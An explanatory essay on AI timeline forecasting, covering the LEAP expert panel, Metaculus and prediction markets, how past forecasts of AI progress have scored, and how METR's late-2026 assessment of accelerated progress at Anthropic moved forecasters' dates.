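The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. It surveys the same people in regular waves, with new questions each time. The panel consists of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote a total of 460,000 words of explanation, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). By comparison, the AI Impacts survey takes about 15 minutes.

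The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI, in the sense of an affordable commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so workers who improve by using AI don't raise the bar. The word "every" makes the definition strict. A system that outclassed lawyers, programmers and accountants but not school counsellors would fail. (A footnote in the institute's write-up gives a different standard, top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical tasks.)

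The experts gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, their median year is 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives rough overall chances of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, and their median year of 2047 is only three years earlier, a small difference compared with the 26 years between the experts' quartiles.

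The panel's longer-range answers are cautious. In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80 percent success on METR's tasks. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened, so reaching eight hours would take 2.4 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that would happen in early 2027, but the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037.

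The experts' answer also fits poorly with their own short-term forecast. They expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the figure would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. These are medians of separate answers, so each expert may have been consistent, but the panel as a whole seems to follow the trend for a few months and then give it much less weight.

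The panel came to expect more of AI over its first nine months. Panelists rate technologies on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' expected level for AI by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In a later wave, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panelists answered questions about consequences such as economic growth and deaths from disease under slow and rapid progress.

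When a panel's members also judge the outcome, the forecasting questions need careful wording. In the first wave, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario. Their answer was 23 percent, which the institute initially reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that 23 percent of panellists will choose the scenario thinks there is almost no chance that most will. The institute corrected its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics pointed this out. The AGI question in wave 8 avoids the problem by asking for the chance that a majority will agree.

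### A pilot study on faster AI research

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on the feedback loop. Forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among AI forecasting experts and 8 percent among superforecasters.

The superforecasters' estimate for a tripled pace rose to 18 percent when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. They are therefore sceptical mostly because they expect bottlenecks after AI masters research tasks, and less because they doubt it will master them. METR's October assessment that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled does not meet the study's condition, but it makes 8 percent look low.

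Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers broadly agreed on the path from coding assistants to autonomous AI developers, but disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, but 20 of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

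### Metaculus and prediction markets

On the forecasting site Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability distribution and change it at any time. The site combines the forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight, and awards points for accuracy. Its scoring, like the Brier score, makes honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but reports q, the expected Brier penalty is

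p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is lowest when q = p. The incentive is weak for distant dates, because nobody learns their score until the question closes.

According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus forecasts for AGI have moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, or around 2030, even for a question that requires robotics. This is much earlier than the LEAP experts' date. But the Metaculus questions have quite different rules. The more demanding one requires a single system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers exam questions in dozens of subjects, solves job-interview programming problems and assembles a detailed model car from written instructions. An easier question uses a simpler Turing test, a language puzzle, the maths section of the SAT and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

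Rules like these can resolve a question too early or too late. A system might satisfy every item on the easier list and still be unable to hold down a job. The SAT rule allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and no company has a commercial reason to follow that limit, so a capable system could go untested for years. The robot requirement could also keep the harder question open long after AI has surpassed people at everything done on a computer.

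Some forecasting questions are resolved by what a person or company says. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 20.5 percent chance that he would do so by 2050. Bostrom could say so prematurely, or never comment. Traders on prediction markets have bet on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by a certain date, but a company can time such an announcement to suit its business.

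Prediction markets reward accuracy with money. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens is worth 60 cents to someone who thinks the event is 60 percent likely, provided it pays out soon. If it pays out in four years and savings earn 5 percent a year, it is worth only 0.60 / 1.05⁴, or 49 cents. The same trader would bet against the event only if the contract cost more than 67 cents. Between 49 and 67 cents, the trader does better by keeping the money in the bank, so long-dated prices are imprecise estimates of probability unless the exchange pays interest. Contracts on AGI have a further problem, because winnings may be worth much less, or much more, in a world that AGI has transformed.

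### What company leaders predict

Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026 that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. In a July 2025 interview with Lex Fridman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave roughly even odds of AGI by 2030. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei leads, told the White House in March 2025 that it expected AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI has announced a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but said the company might completely fail to reach it. Of these statements, only Hassabis's gives both a date and a probability.

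These leaders have an interest in predicting short timelines, because such predictions help them attract investors and staff. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s remark that the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing". Statements in a filing such as Anthropic's S-1 deserve more weight than interviews, because investors can sue over a misleading filing.

The leaders also have private information about unreleased models, but it probably puts them months rather than decades ahead of outsiders. In November, Anthropic's best internal model was 7 points ahead of its best public one on the company's own index. The industry's best models have recently gained about 15 points a year on the similar Epoch Capabilities Index, so the lead amounts to roughly half a year. Leaders may also know about promising research that has not yet produced a model, which outsiders can't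 quantify.

Short timelines are also common among Anthropic's employees. Sacher and colleagues found that more than half of them expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of Anthropic's staff and 26 percent of other adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. The staff have better access to AI and do work that suits it unusually well, so some of the gap in expectations reflects experience rather than optimism. But people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic.

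### Why the dates differ by decades

In August 2026, the three forecasters behind the AI Futures Model had medians between November 2027 and January 2030 for the Automated Coder. The LEAP experts' date for AGI is at least twenty years later. Much of the gap comes from the difference in milestones, since an Automated Coder only has to replace programmers at an AI company. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey in which the median researcher gave even odds of automating 90 percent of human tasks within 25 years, but 99 percent only within 50.

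Differences in definition don't fully explain the differences between forecasts. LEAP's date is slightly later than the AI Impacts date of 2047, even though HLMI includes physical tasks, such as wiring a house, that LEAP's definition leaves out. Leaving out those tasks should make LEAP's date much earlier.

AI is changing so fast that a poll's date matters more than usual. When researchers answered the 2023 survey, GPT-4 had a time horizon of a few minutes. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra's was about a working week, roughly nine doublings longer. LEAP's wave 8 is much newer, but it closed before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz describes how that assessment led many forecasters to revise their dates. Quoting 2047 or 2050 as experts' current view is therefore risky.

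The deepest disagreement is about method. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often comparable things have happened, and then adjust it, whereas simulations start from a mechanism. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple base rate for AGI. After n years without success, and with no other information, the chance of success within the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). AI research began in 1956, so n is 70 as of 2026. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then 24/95, or about 25 percent, and it reaches 50 percent in 2097.

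Suppose a simulation gives a 95 percent chance of AGI by 2050. A forecaster who gives the simulation weight w and the 25 percent base rate weight 1 − w gets an overall chance of 0.95w + 0.25(1 − w). This equals the LEAP experts' 40 percent when w is about 0.2. Few panellists would have done this calculation, but it shows how someone can take the simulations seriously and still give a date decades later. The base rate ignores everything known about AI except that AGI hasn't arrived yet, and the evidence of 2026 is a strong reason to give it less weight.

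Who agrees to take part also affects the result. In the 2018 survey, people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two general AI conferences. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 among people who chose to enter a public contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. They were forecasting AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, which is at least as demanding as LEAP's definition except on price. Entrants who follow AI closely enough to predict benchmark scores may know more about it than the average researcher, or may just be more excited about it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that entrants with short and long timelines scored about equally well, so the 2025 results don't settle which explanation is right.

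## How past forecasts of AI progress have scored

No panel's or forecaster's median date for AGI has arrived yet, so nobody can score those dates directly. But forecasters have also predicted more checkable outcomes, such as benchmark results and revenue, and by late 2026 enough of these predictions had resolved to show who had underestimated the pace of progress and who had overestimated it.

### Accuracy and calibration

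The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For an event that happened, a 10 percent forecast scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and a 40 percent forecast scores (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. For an event that didn't happen, the same forecasts score 0.01 and 0.16. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way.

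A single event is weak evidence of who forecasts better. The 10 percent forecast scores 0.45 worse than the other forecast if the event happens and 0.15 better if it doesn't, so its average score is worse only if the true chance was above 25 percent.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20 percent chance should occur, and their 80 percent ranges should contain the answer about four times out of five. Checking this takes many forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives five 80 percent ranges will miss the answer with two or more of them about a quarter of the time.

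### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and himself (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Several of the forecasts come from the LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, above most of the panel) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
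| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's averages) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
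| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders mostly expected advances a little too early, and Todd suggests reading their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". The wait could then be up to three times as long as predicted. That adds at most a year to a six-month forecast, but the same ratio turns a forecast of AGI in two years into a range of two to six years.

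AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker of prominent predictions, had settled five by August and graded four of them wrong. Those four include Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five prominent predictions are not a fair sample, and pass-or-fail grades don't show how late a prediction came true. Karpathy thought coding agents began to work in December 2025, so Altman may have been wrong by only months, at least for programming.

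Todd made five formal forecasts that he could at least partly check. Three were within his stated ranges, and the other two were much too low. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high, though probably still within his range. His worst forecast gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a math problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by December 2027. AI did so more than a year early, which gave him a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict this, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

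Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores, where a small gain in percentage points can be a large gain in log-odds. A rise from 2 to 4 percent is a log-odds gain of 0.7, nearly as much as a rise from 10 to 20 percent (0.8) and far more than one from 10 to 12 percent (0.2). Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterward.

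The forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, but most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The record therefore doesn't yet count against people who expect the economy to change slowly.

### Other scorecards

The Forecasting Research Institute has scored its own 2022 tournament. According to You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent*, superforecasters had given the AI results that later occurred an average chance of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent. If every forecast had equalled its group's average, the Brier scores would be 0.82 and 0.57, both much worse than forecasting 50 percent each time. These averages cover only results that occurred, so a forecaster who expected everything to happen would score best. A fair comparison of the two groups would also include milestones that AI failed to reach.

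Other forecasting records look better. In 2023, after ChatGPT had surprised much of the press, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 narrower milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey with what AI could already do. It judged the experts "just right".

The 421 people who entered the public contest to forecast AI progress in 2025 overestimated some results and underestimated others. Epoch AI found their median forecasts close to the results on FrontierMath and RE-Bench but too low on OSWorld and on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected a top score of 88 percent, but the best model scored 81 percent. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

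The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partial ones. The predictions don't include probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were well calibrated, since a 48 percent hit rate would be good for predictions made with 50 percent confidence but poor for ones made with 90 percent. Many of the predictions concern business and politics. The report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists the collapse of Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm and a US backlash against data centres among its best. The backlash prediction earned only a partial grade because it also included an effect on the 2026 elections.

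### How fast the *AI 2027* scenario is coming true

The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* by speed. If the scenario had something happening after nine months and it happens after 12, reality is moving at 75 percent of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario had the leading company reach a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it that October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

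In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace their AI 2027 scenario predicted. They had only 15 quantitative predictions to grade, and seven concerned compute, so they averaged by category to keep compute from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75 percent. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025 and it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the forecast, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

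The grade for time horizons depends heavily on which forecast they are compared with. The 80 percent horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical scenario-matching run of the team's April 2025 model. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had published with the scenario, but that curve contained an error.

In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent, which Todd considers one of the best records of any forecast. Some of the increase may be because the new grading dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench one. But there was also real progress. The scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and by Todd's figures Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

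The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate. It described China consolidating its AI projects under the state in mid-2026, but the project's forecasters see no sign of this. They say their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, although they suspect the survey they used measures it badly. They also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February they estimated the lead at two months at most.

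At 75 percent of the scenario's pace, the project's date for full automation of coding is mid-2027. At 60 percent, it moves to early 2028. Both dates imply that full automation comes about 20 months into the scenario, so a pace of 70 to 90 percent gives dates between about February and September 2027.

This calculation assumes a constant pace, but the scenario speeds up sharply in 2027, once AI does most of the research. The grades so far cover only the slower part, and two scenarios can agree closely until 2026 and then diverge completely. Grades can also change quickly. In August, the project estimated that AI's contribution to research was well behind the scenario. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

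### Two forecasters since 2021

Kokotajlo and Lifland have kept unusually complete records of their medians. The table gives their dates for AGI, which they now define as TED-AI.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 (for transformative AI) |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 from December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
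| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Their dates for the Automated Coder are separate and earlier. Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo's date moved from late 2029 to November 2027, and Lifland's from early 2032 to January 2030. In November the team gave a probability for AGI instead of a median, putting the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

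Some press coverage in January 2026 confused most likely years with medians, and some also confused the two forecasters. The model's website displayed results based on Lifland's settings, and the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian and other papers had presented them as Kokotajlo's view. Lifland's AGI median was four years later than Kokotajlo's, so this mistake alone could make the forecast appear to have moved much later.

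Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for the arrival of AGI were 31 years apart in 2021 and about four years apart by 2026, almost entirely because Lifland's moved earlier. In 2021 he had discounted short timelines because he thought people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on AI and its safety. He moved his median earlier in 2022 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. Kokotajlo's median has moved much less overall and has gone back and forth more often.

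### What the revisions say about confidence

A forecaster who gives an event a 30 percent chance but expects to say 40 percent next year should say 40 percent now. A calibrated forecaster therefore can't predict the direction of the next revision. This rule applies to probabilities and only roughly to medians, which can drift later as time passes without AGI arriving. Even so, Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests he was reacting too slowly to the evidence.

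Frequent reversals suggest the opposite mistake, overreacting to news. For a calibrated forecaster, the squared changes in a probability p should on average add up to the fall in p(1 − p), which measures the remaining uncertainty. If a forecast starts at 50 percent, the expected total is 0.25 by the time the question resolves. If it then falls to 20 percent and returns to 50, the two changes add 0.09 each, using up 0.18 of that total, but the forecaster is as uncertain as before. One such swing may be bad luck, but several would mean that the forecaster is reacting to noise.

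Since 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI has moved roughly from 2027 to late 2030 and back towards 2027. Mowshowitz thinks that in the latest revisions, many people were correcting their failure to respond to earlier evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI. This may be only part of the explanation, because the evidence in 2025 was mixed. Early that year, ryan_greenblatt saw reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress, which might have brought eight-hour time horizons by August. GPT-5's time horizon was just over two hours, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Models passed eight hours about six months later.

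Changes to the forecasters' models also caused some of the revisions, including much of the four years that Lifland added to his forecast between April and November 2025. A forecast's stated range should allow for errors in the model as well as uncertainty about the technology. By that standard, Lifland's very wide December 2025 range for the Automated Coder, from 2027 to 2085, was sensible, and it easily allows for a four-year revision.

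A forecaster's judgement of an old forecast can change just as quickly. In August 2026, Lifland wrote that he was glad to have chosen 2030 as his median for a superhuman coder in April 2025, although his model gave December 2028. Three months later, he expected AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027, earlier than both dates.

### From benchmarks to AGI dates

The record contains less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because a general speedup in AI raises scores on maths, programming and long tasks together. If n questions have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five questions with a correlation of 0.7 provide about as much as 1.3 independent questions. Todd's list is therefore close to a single observation that progress from 2025 to 2026 was faster than most people expected, and anyone who was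 optimistic for any reason would have scored well.

A forecast's score also depends on when it is graded. In late 2025, the fastest forecasts looked too fast, and Kokotajlo was moving his dates later. By late 2026, nearly all forecasts looked too slow. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the path to AGI and puts AI revenue well below his figure of roughly $100 billion a year, but OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that level in July.

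In most of these cases, the forecasters or the organisations that collected the forecasts also graded them. Todd decided which of his informal predictions to count, and the AI Futures Project decided which predictions to drop. Both were open about their misses, and the AI Futures Project published its calculations, but independent grading of a list of predictions fixed in advance would provide stronger evidence.

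Short-range questions dominate any record of AI forecasts because they resolve first. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, looking from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly. Long-range questions would be most useful for judging AGI forecasts, but they take years to resolve, and by then the forecasters have usually changed their methods.

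Long-range forecasts can also fail in ways that benchmark questions don't test. For example, Cotra's 2020 report greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her main source for steady improvement was a study of six image-recognition models, in which the compute needed for a given result halved about every 16 months. She assumed progress would be even slower.

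Some forecasts are conditional, such as AGI dates that assume no deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies do slow AI down, nobody will ever find out whether those dates were right. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still have to learn how their performance declines on less ordinary questions, including conditional ones. Researchers have to learn the same about human forecasters.

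Success at short range should therefore count only a little in judging AGI dates. People who expected 32 percent on a test that reached 94 percent underestimated how fast AI was improving, and an AGI forecast that starts from the same estimate should move earlier. The record is much weaker evidence about the later steps. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines usually doubt the step from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything, and no benchmark result so far has tested that step. In the 2025 contest, entrants' AGI timelines made little difference to their scores, which fits this view.

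The first direct tests come in 2027. Anthropic's prediction of Nobel-level AI comes due early that year, and Redwood Research gave it only about a 6 percent chance. Redwood's forecast will have a Brier score of 0.004 if the prediction fails and 0.88 if it comes true. The AI Futures Project's forecast for TED-AI comes due at the end of the year. A 65 percent forecast would score 0.12 if TED-AI arrives by then and 0.42 if it doesn't. A 35 percent forecast would score the reverse, so the result will only slightly favour one forecaster on the team over another.

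## What evidence shifts the forecasts

Forecasters revise a milestone's expected date on indirect evidence, such as a new time horizon measurement or an estimate of how fast one company is improving its models. In November 2026, several moved their dates by a year or more because of METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### How far one result should move a forecast

The standard rule for revising a probability is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to apply to odds:

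new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI will take over most AI research within a year. An evaluator then reports that a company's progress has doubled. The forecaster thinks this result had a 50 percent chance if AI will take over the research that soon, and a 10 percent chance otherwise. The ratio of these two chances is 5, so the odds become 5 to 4, and the probability rises to 5/9, or about 56 percent.

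But the company may just have been late to adopt a new training method. If that possibility adds 30 percentage points to the chance of the result under both hypotheses, the chances become 80 and 40 percent. The ratio is now 2, the odds are 2 to 4, and the probability rises only to 33 percent. Two people can therefore accept the same measurement and differ by 23 points because they disagree about what else could have caused it.

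The same evidence is easy to count twice, because much of what forecasters wrote in November rests on METR's assessment. Someone who multiplied the odds by 5 for the assessment and by 5 again for an article based on it would reach 25 to 4, or 86 percent.

Forecasters should change their forecasts little in response to evidence they already expected. Mowshowitz asks what people thought METR would find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their internal pace. For anyone who already believed those statements, METR's findings had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

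### A result the model had given under 4 percent

The AI Futures Project published its revision on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment. METR had found that Anthropic's capability index was rising by about 29 points a year, up from about 15, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR judged that the overall pace of progress had roughly doubled and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

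The speedup due to AI can be calculated from these two figures in several ways. If AI supplies 80 percent of the extra progress, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI speeds progress up by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or 1.67. Dividing the credit on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. Adding AI's share to the old pace gives 1.8. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7. The choice of method matters much less than METR's uncertainty about the doubling. On the logarithmic scale, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives a speedup due to AI of 1.2 to 2.4.

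In August, the team wrote that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident in its forecasts. But even the most aggressive of those forecasts, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4 percent chance that in November AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times.

Lifland and colleagues first left the model unchanged and discarded the simulation runs that didn't match the new estimate. Out of 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 would have reached 1.7. Among the matching runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is February 2027. The date is this early partly because AI already has good research taste in these runs, matching a median human researcher by September 2026 in the median run.

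Filtering treats the 1.7 speedup as known, although METR's evidence is much weaker than that. Suppose 4 percent of the runs have a speedup of 1.7 and METR's findings are five times as likely in those runs as in the others. The fast runs should then make up (0.04 × 5) / (0.04 × 5 + 0.96), or 17 percent, of the total. The February date is best read as a conditional forecast of when a SAR would arrive if AI is speeding up progress this much and the model is otherwise right.

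The team then also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, and the dates moved later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but the runs that reach 1.7 by November typically climb even faster. For example, if a run starts at 1.1 in May, its gain has to rise from 0.1 to 0.7, doubling every 2.1 months. If a run starts at 1.2, its gain doubles every 3.3 months. Three more doublings would take about six months in the first run and ten in the second.

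### Simpler extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues also used several methods that don't need the full model.

| Method | SAR arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, runs matching 1.7 in November | February 2027 | Uses a small, extreme share of the runs |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Leaves out further speedup from automation |
| Software research uplift per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 | Depends on how much AI helped a year ago |
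| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | Leaves out further speedup from automation |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | 2027 | Assumes a software intelligence explosion |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 | Staff may overstate it, while exponential growth may be too slow |

With Kokotajlo's setting for the research taste method, AI's taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, or by 6 a year at twice that pace. By a rough calculation at the faster pace, AI that matched the median researcher in September 2026 would match the best researchers six months later, in March 2027, if they are about 3 standard deviations above the median. If AI were instead 2 standard deviations below the median in September, it would need ten months and match them in July. Nobody has measured where AI stands on this scale, so the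 starting point is a judgement.

The third method gives July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago, because all of the speedup must then have happened in the past year. It gives December if the staff's own reports are accurate.

Most of these dates fall in 2027, but they are far from independent. They rely heavily on figures from one company, and several also rely on the same team's idea of what a SAR requires. If Anthropic's recent progress turns out to be a one-time jump, most of the dates will move later together.

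All the authors now think a SAR will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given only even odds of a SAR before 2029. As recently as February, the evidence had suggested later dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated then that, at the pace they had measured, the scenario's final phase, from full coding automation to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay it further.

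### Why the model was wrong

The team considered different parameter values and changes to the model's structure, but called its analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of its leading candidates concerns coding AI that falls just short of an Automated Coder.

That would fit the model's history, because the December 2025 version lowered the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The reduction was too large if nearly complete automation speeds up research much more than estimated.

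A surprising result should also reduce trust in the model as a whole. Suppose a forecaster gave the model 80 percent of the weight and an alternative that predicts faster progress 20 percent. If the model had given the result a 4 percent chance and the alternative had given it 20 percent, the model's weight falls to 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.040), or 44 percent. Alternatively, the model may have been roughly right and METR's estimate too high, as most of the sceptics argue.

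### Same evidence, different forecasts

Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano and Dwarkesh Patel also published new views in November. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave three days of talks on the situation, which Mowshowitz summarises. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI forward by about three years, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
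|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 (previously 2031) |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

These forecasts are closer to each other than their dates suggest, because they are about different events. Christiano's is the most alarming, but it is about what could happen and comes with no probability, so it is compatible with a median several years away. Patel's is about a later milestone than a SAR.

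Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the revisions but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if, without a slowdown, nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He warns against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027, because small differences in acceleration can move the dates a lot.

### The sceptics

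Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but changed position within weeks. Tadepalli now argues that AI can't be helping Anthropic's researchers as much as a large AI-driven speedup would require. The explainer had used a labour uplift of 7. Tadepalli calculates that, with this uplift, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its compute for experiments, than its frontier models.

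OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's compute or 40 percent of its headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3, which would make overall progress 10 to 12 percent faster.

This evidence is useful because respondents considered a concrete trade, which is harder to exaggerate than a multiple. But the comparison is with GPT-5.2, a capable model from December 2025, so it leaves out whatever that model already added. GPT-5.2 also comes from a different company. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be slightly higher than the survey implies.

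More compute for experiments could explain some of the rest. If it were twice its trend level, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast even with no help from AI. The two effects together would make progress about 1.4 times as fast (1.24 × 1.12). That is below METR's main estimate of 2 but matches its result when it included models from all developers.

Tadepalli's other argument is that Google DeepMind's public models were clearly behind six months earlier and now compete with the best. If better internal AI were decisive, the companies that had it should have pulled further ahead. This is only modest evidence that AI's help matters less than METR thinks, because Google could have caught up for other reasons, such as more compute.

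Tadepalli finds it suspicious that people reacted so strongly to METR's assessment and so little to evidence on the other side. In the earlier example, someone raised their forecast from 20 to 56 percent. If they then judged the OpenAI survey and Google's return, taken together, to be twice as likely under the slow hypothesis, they should lower it to 38 percent.

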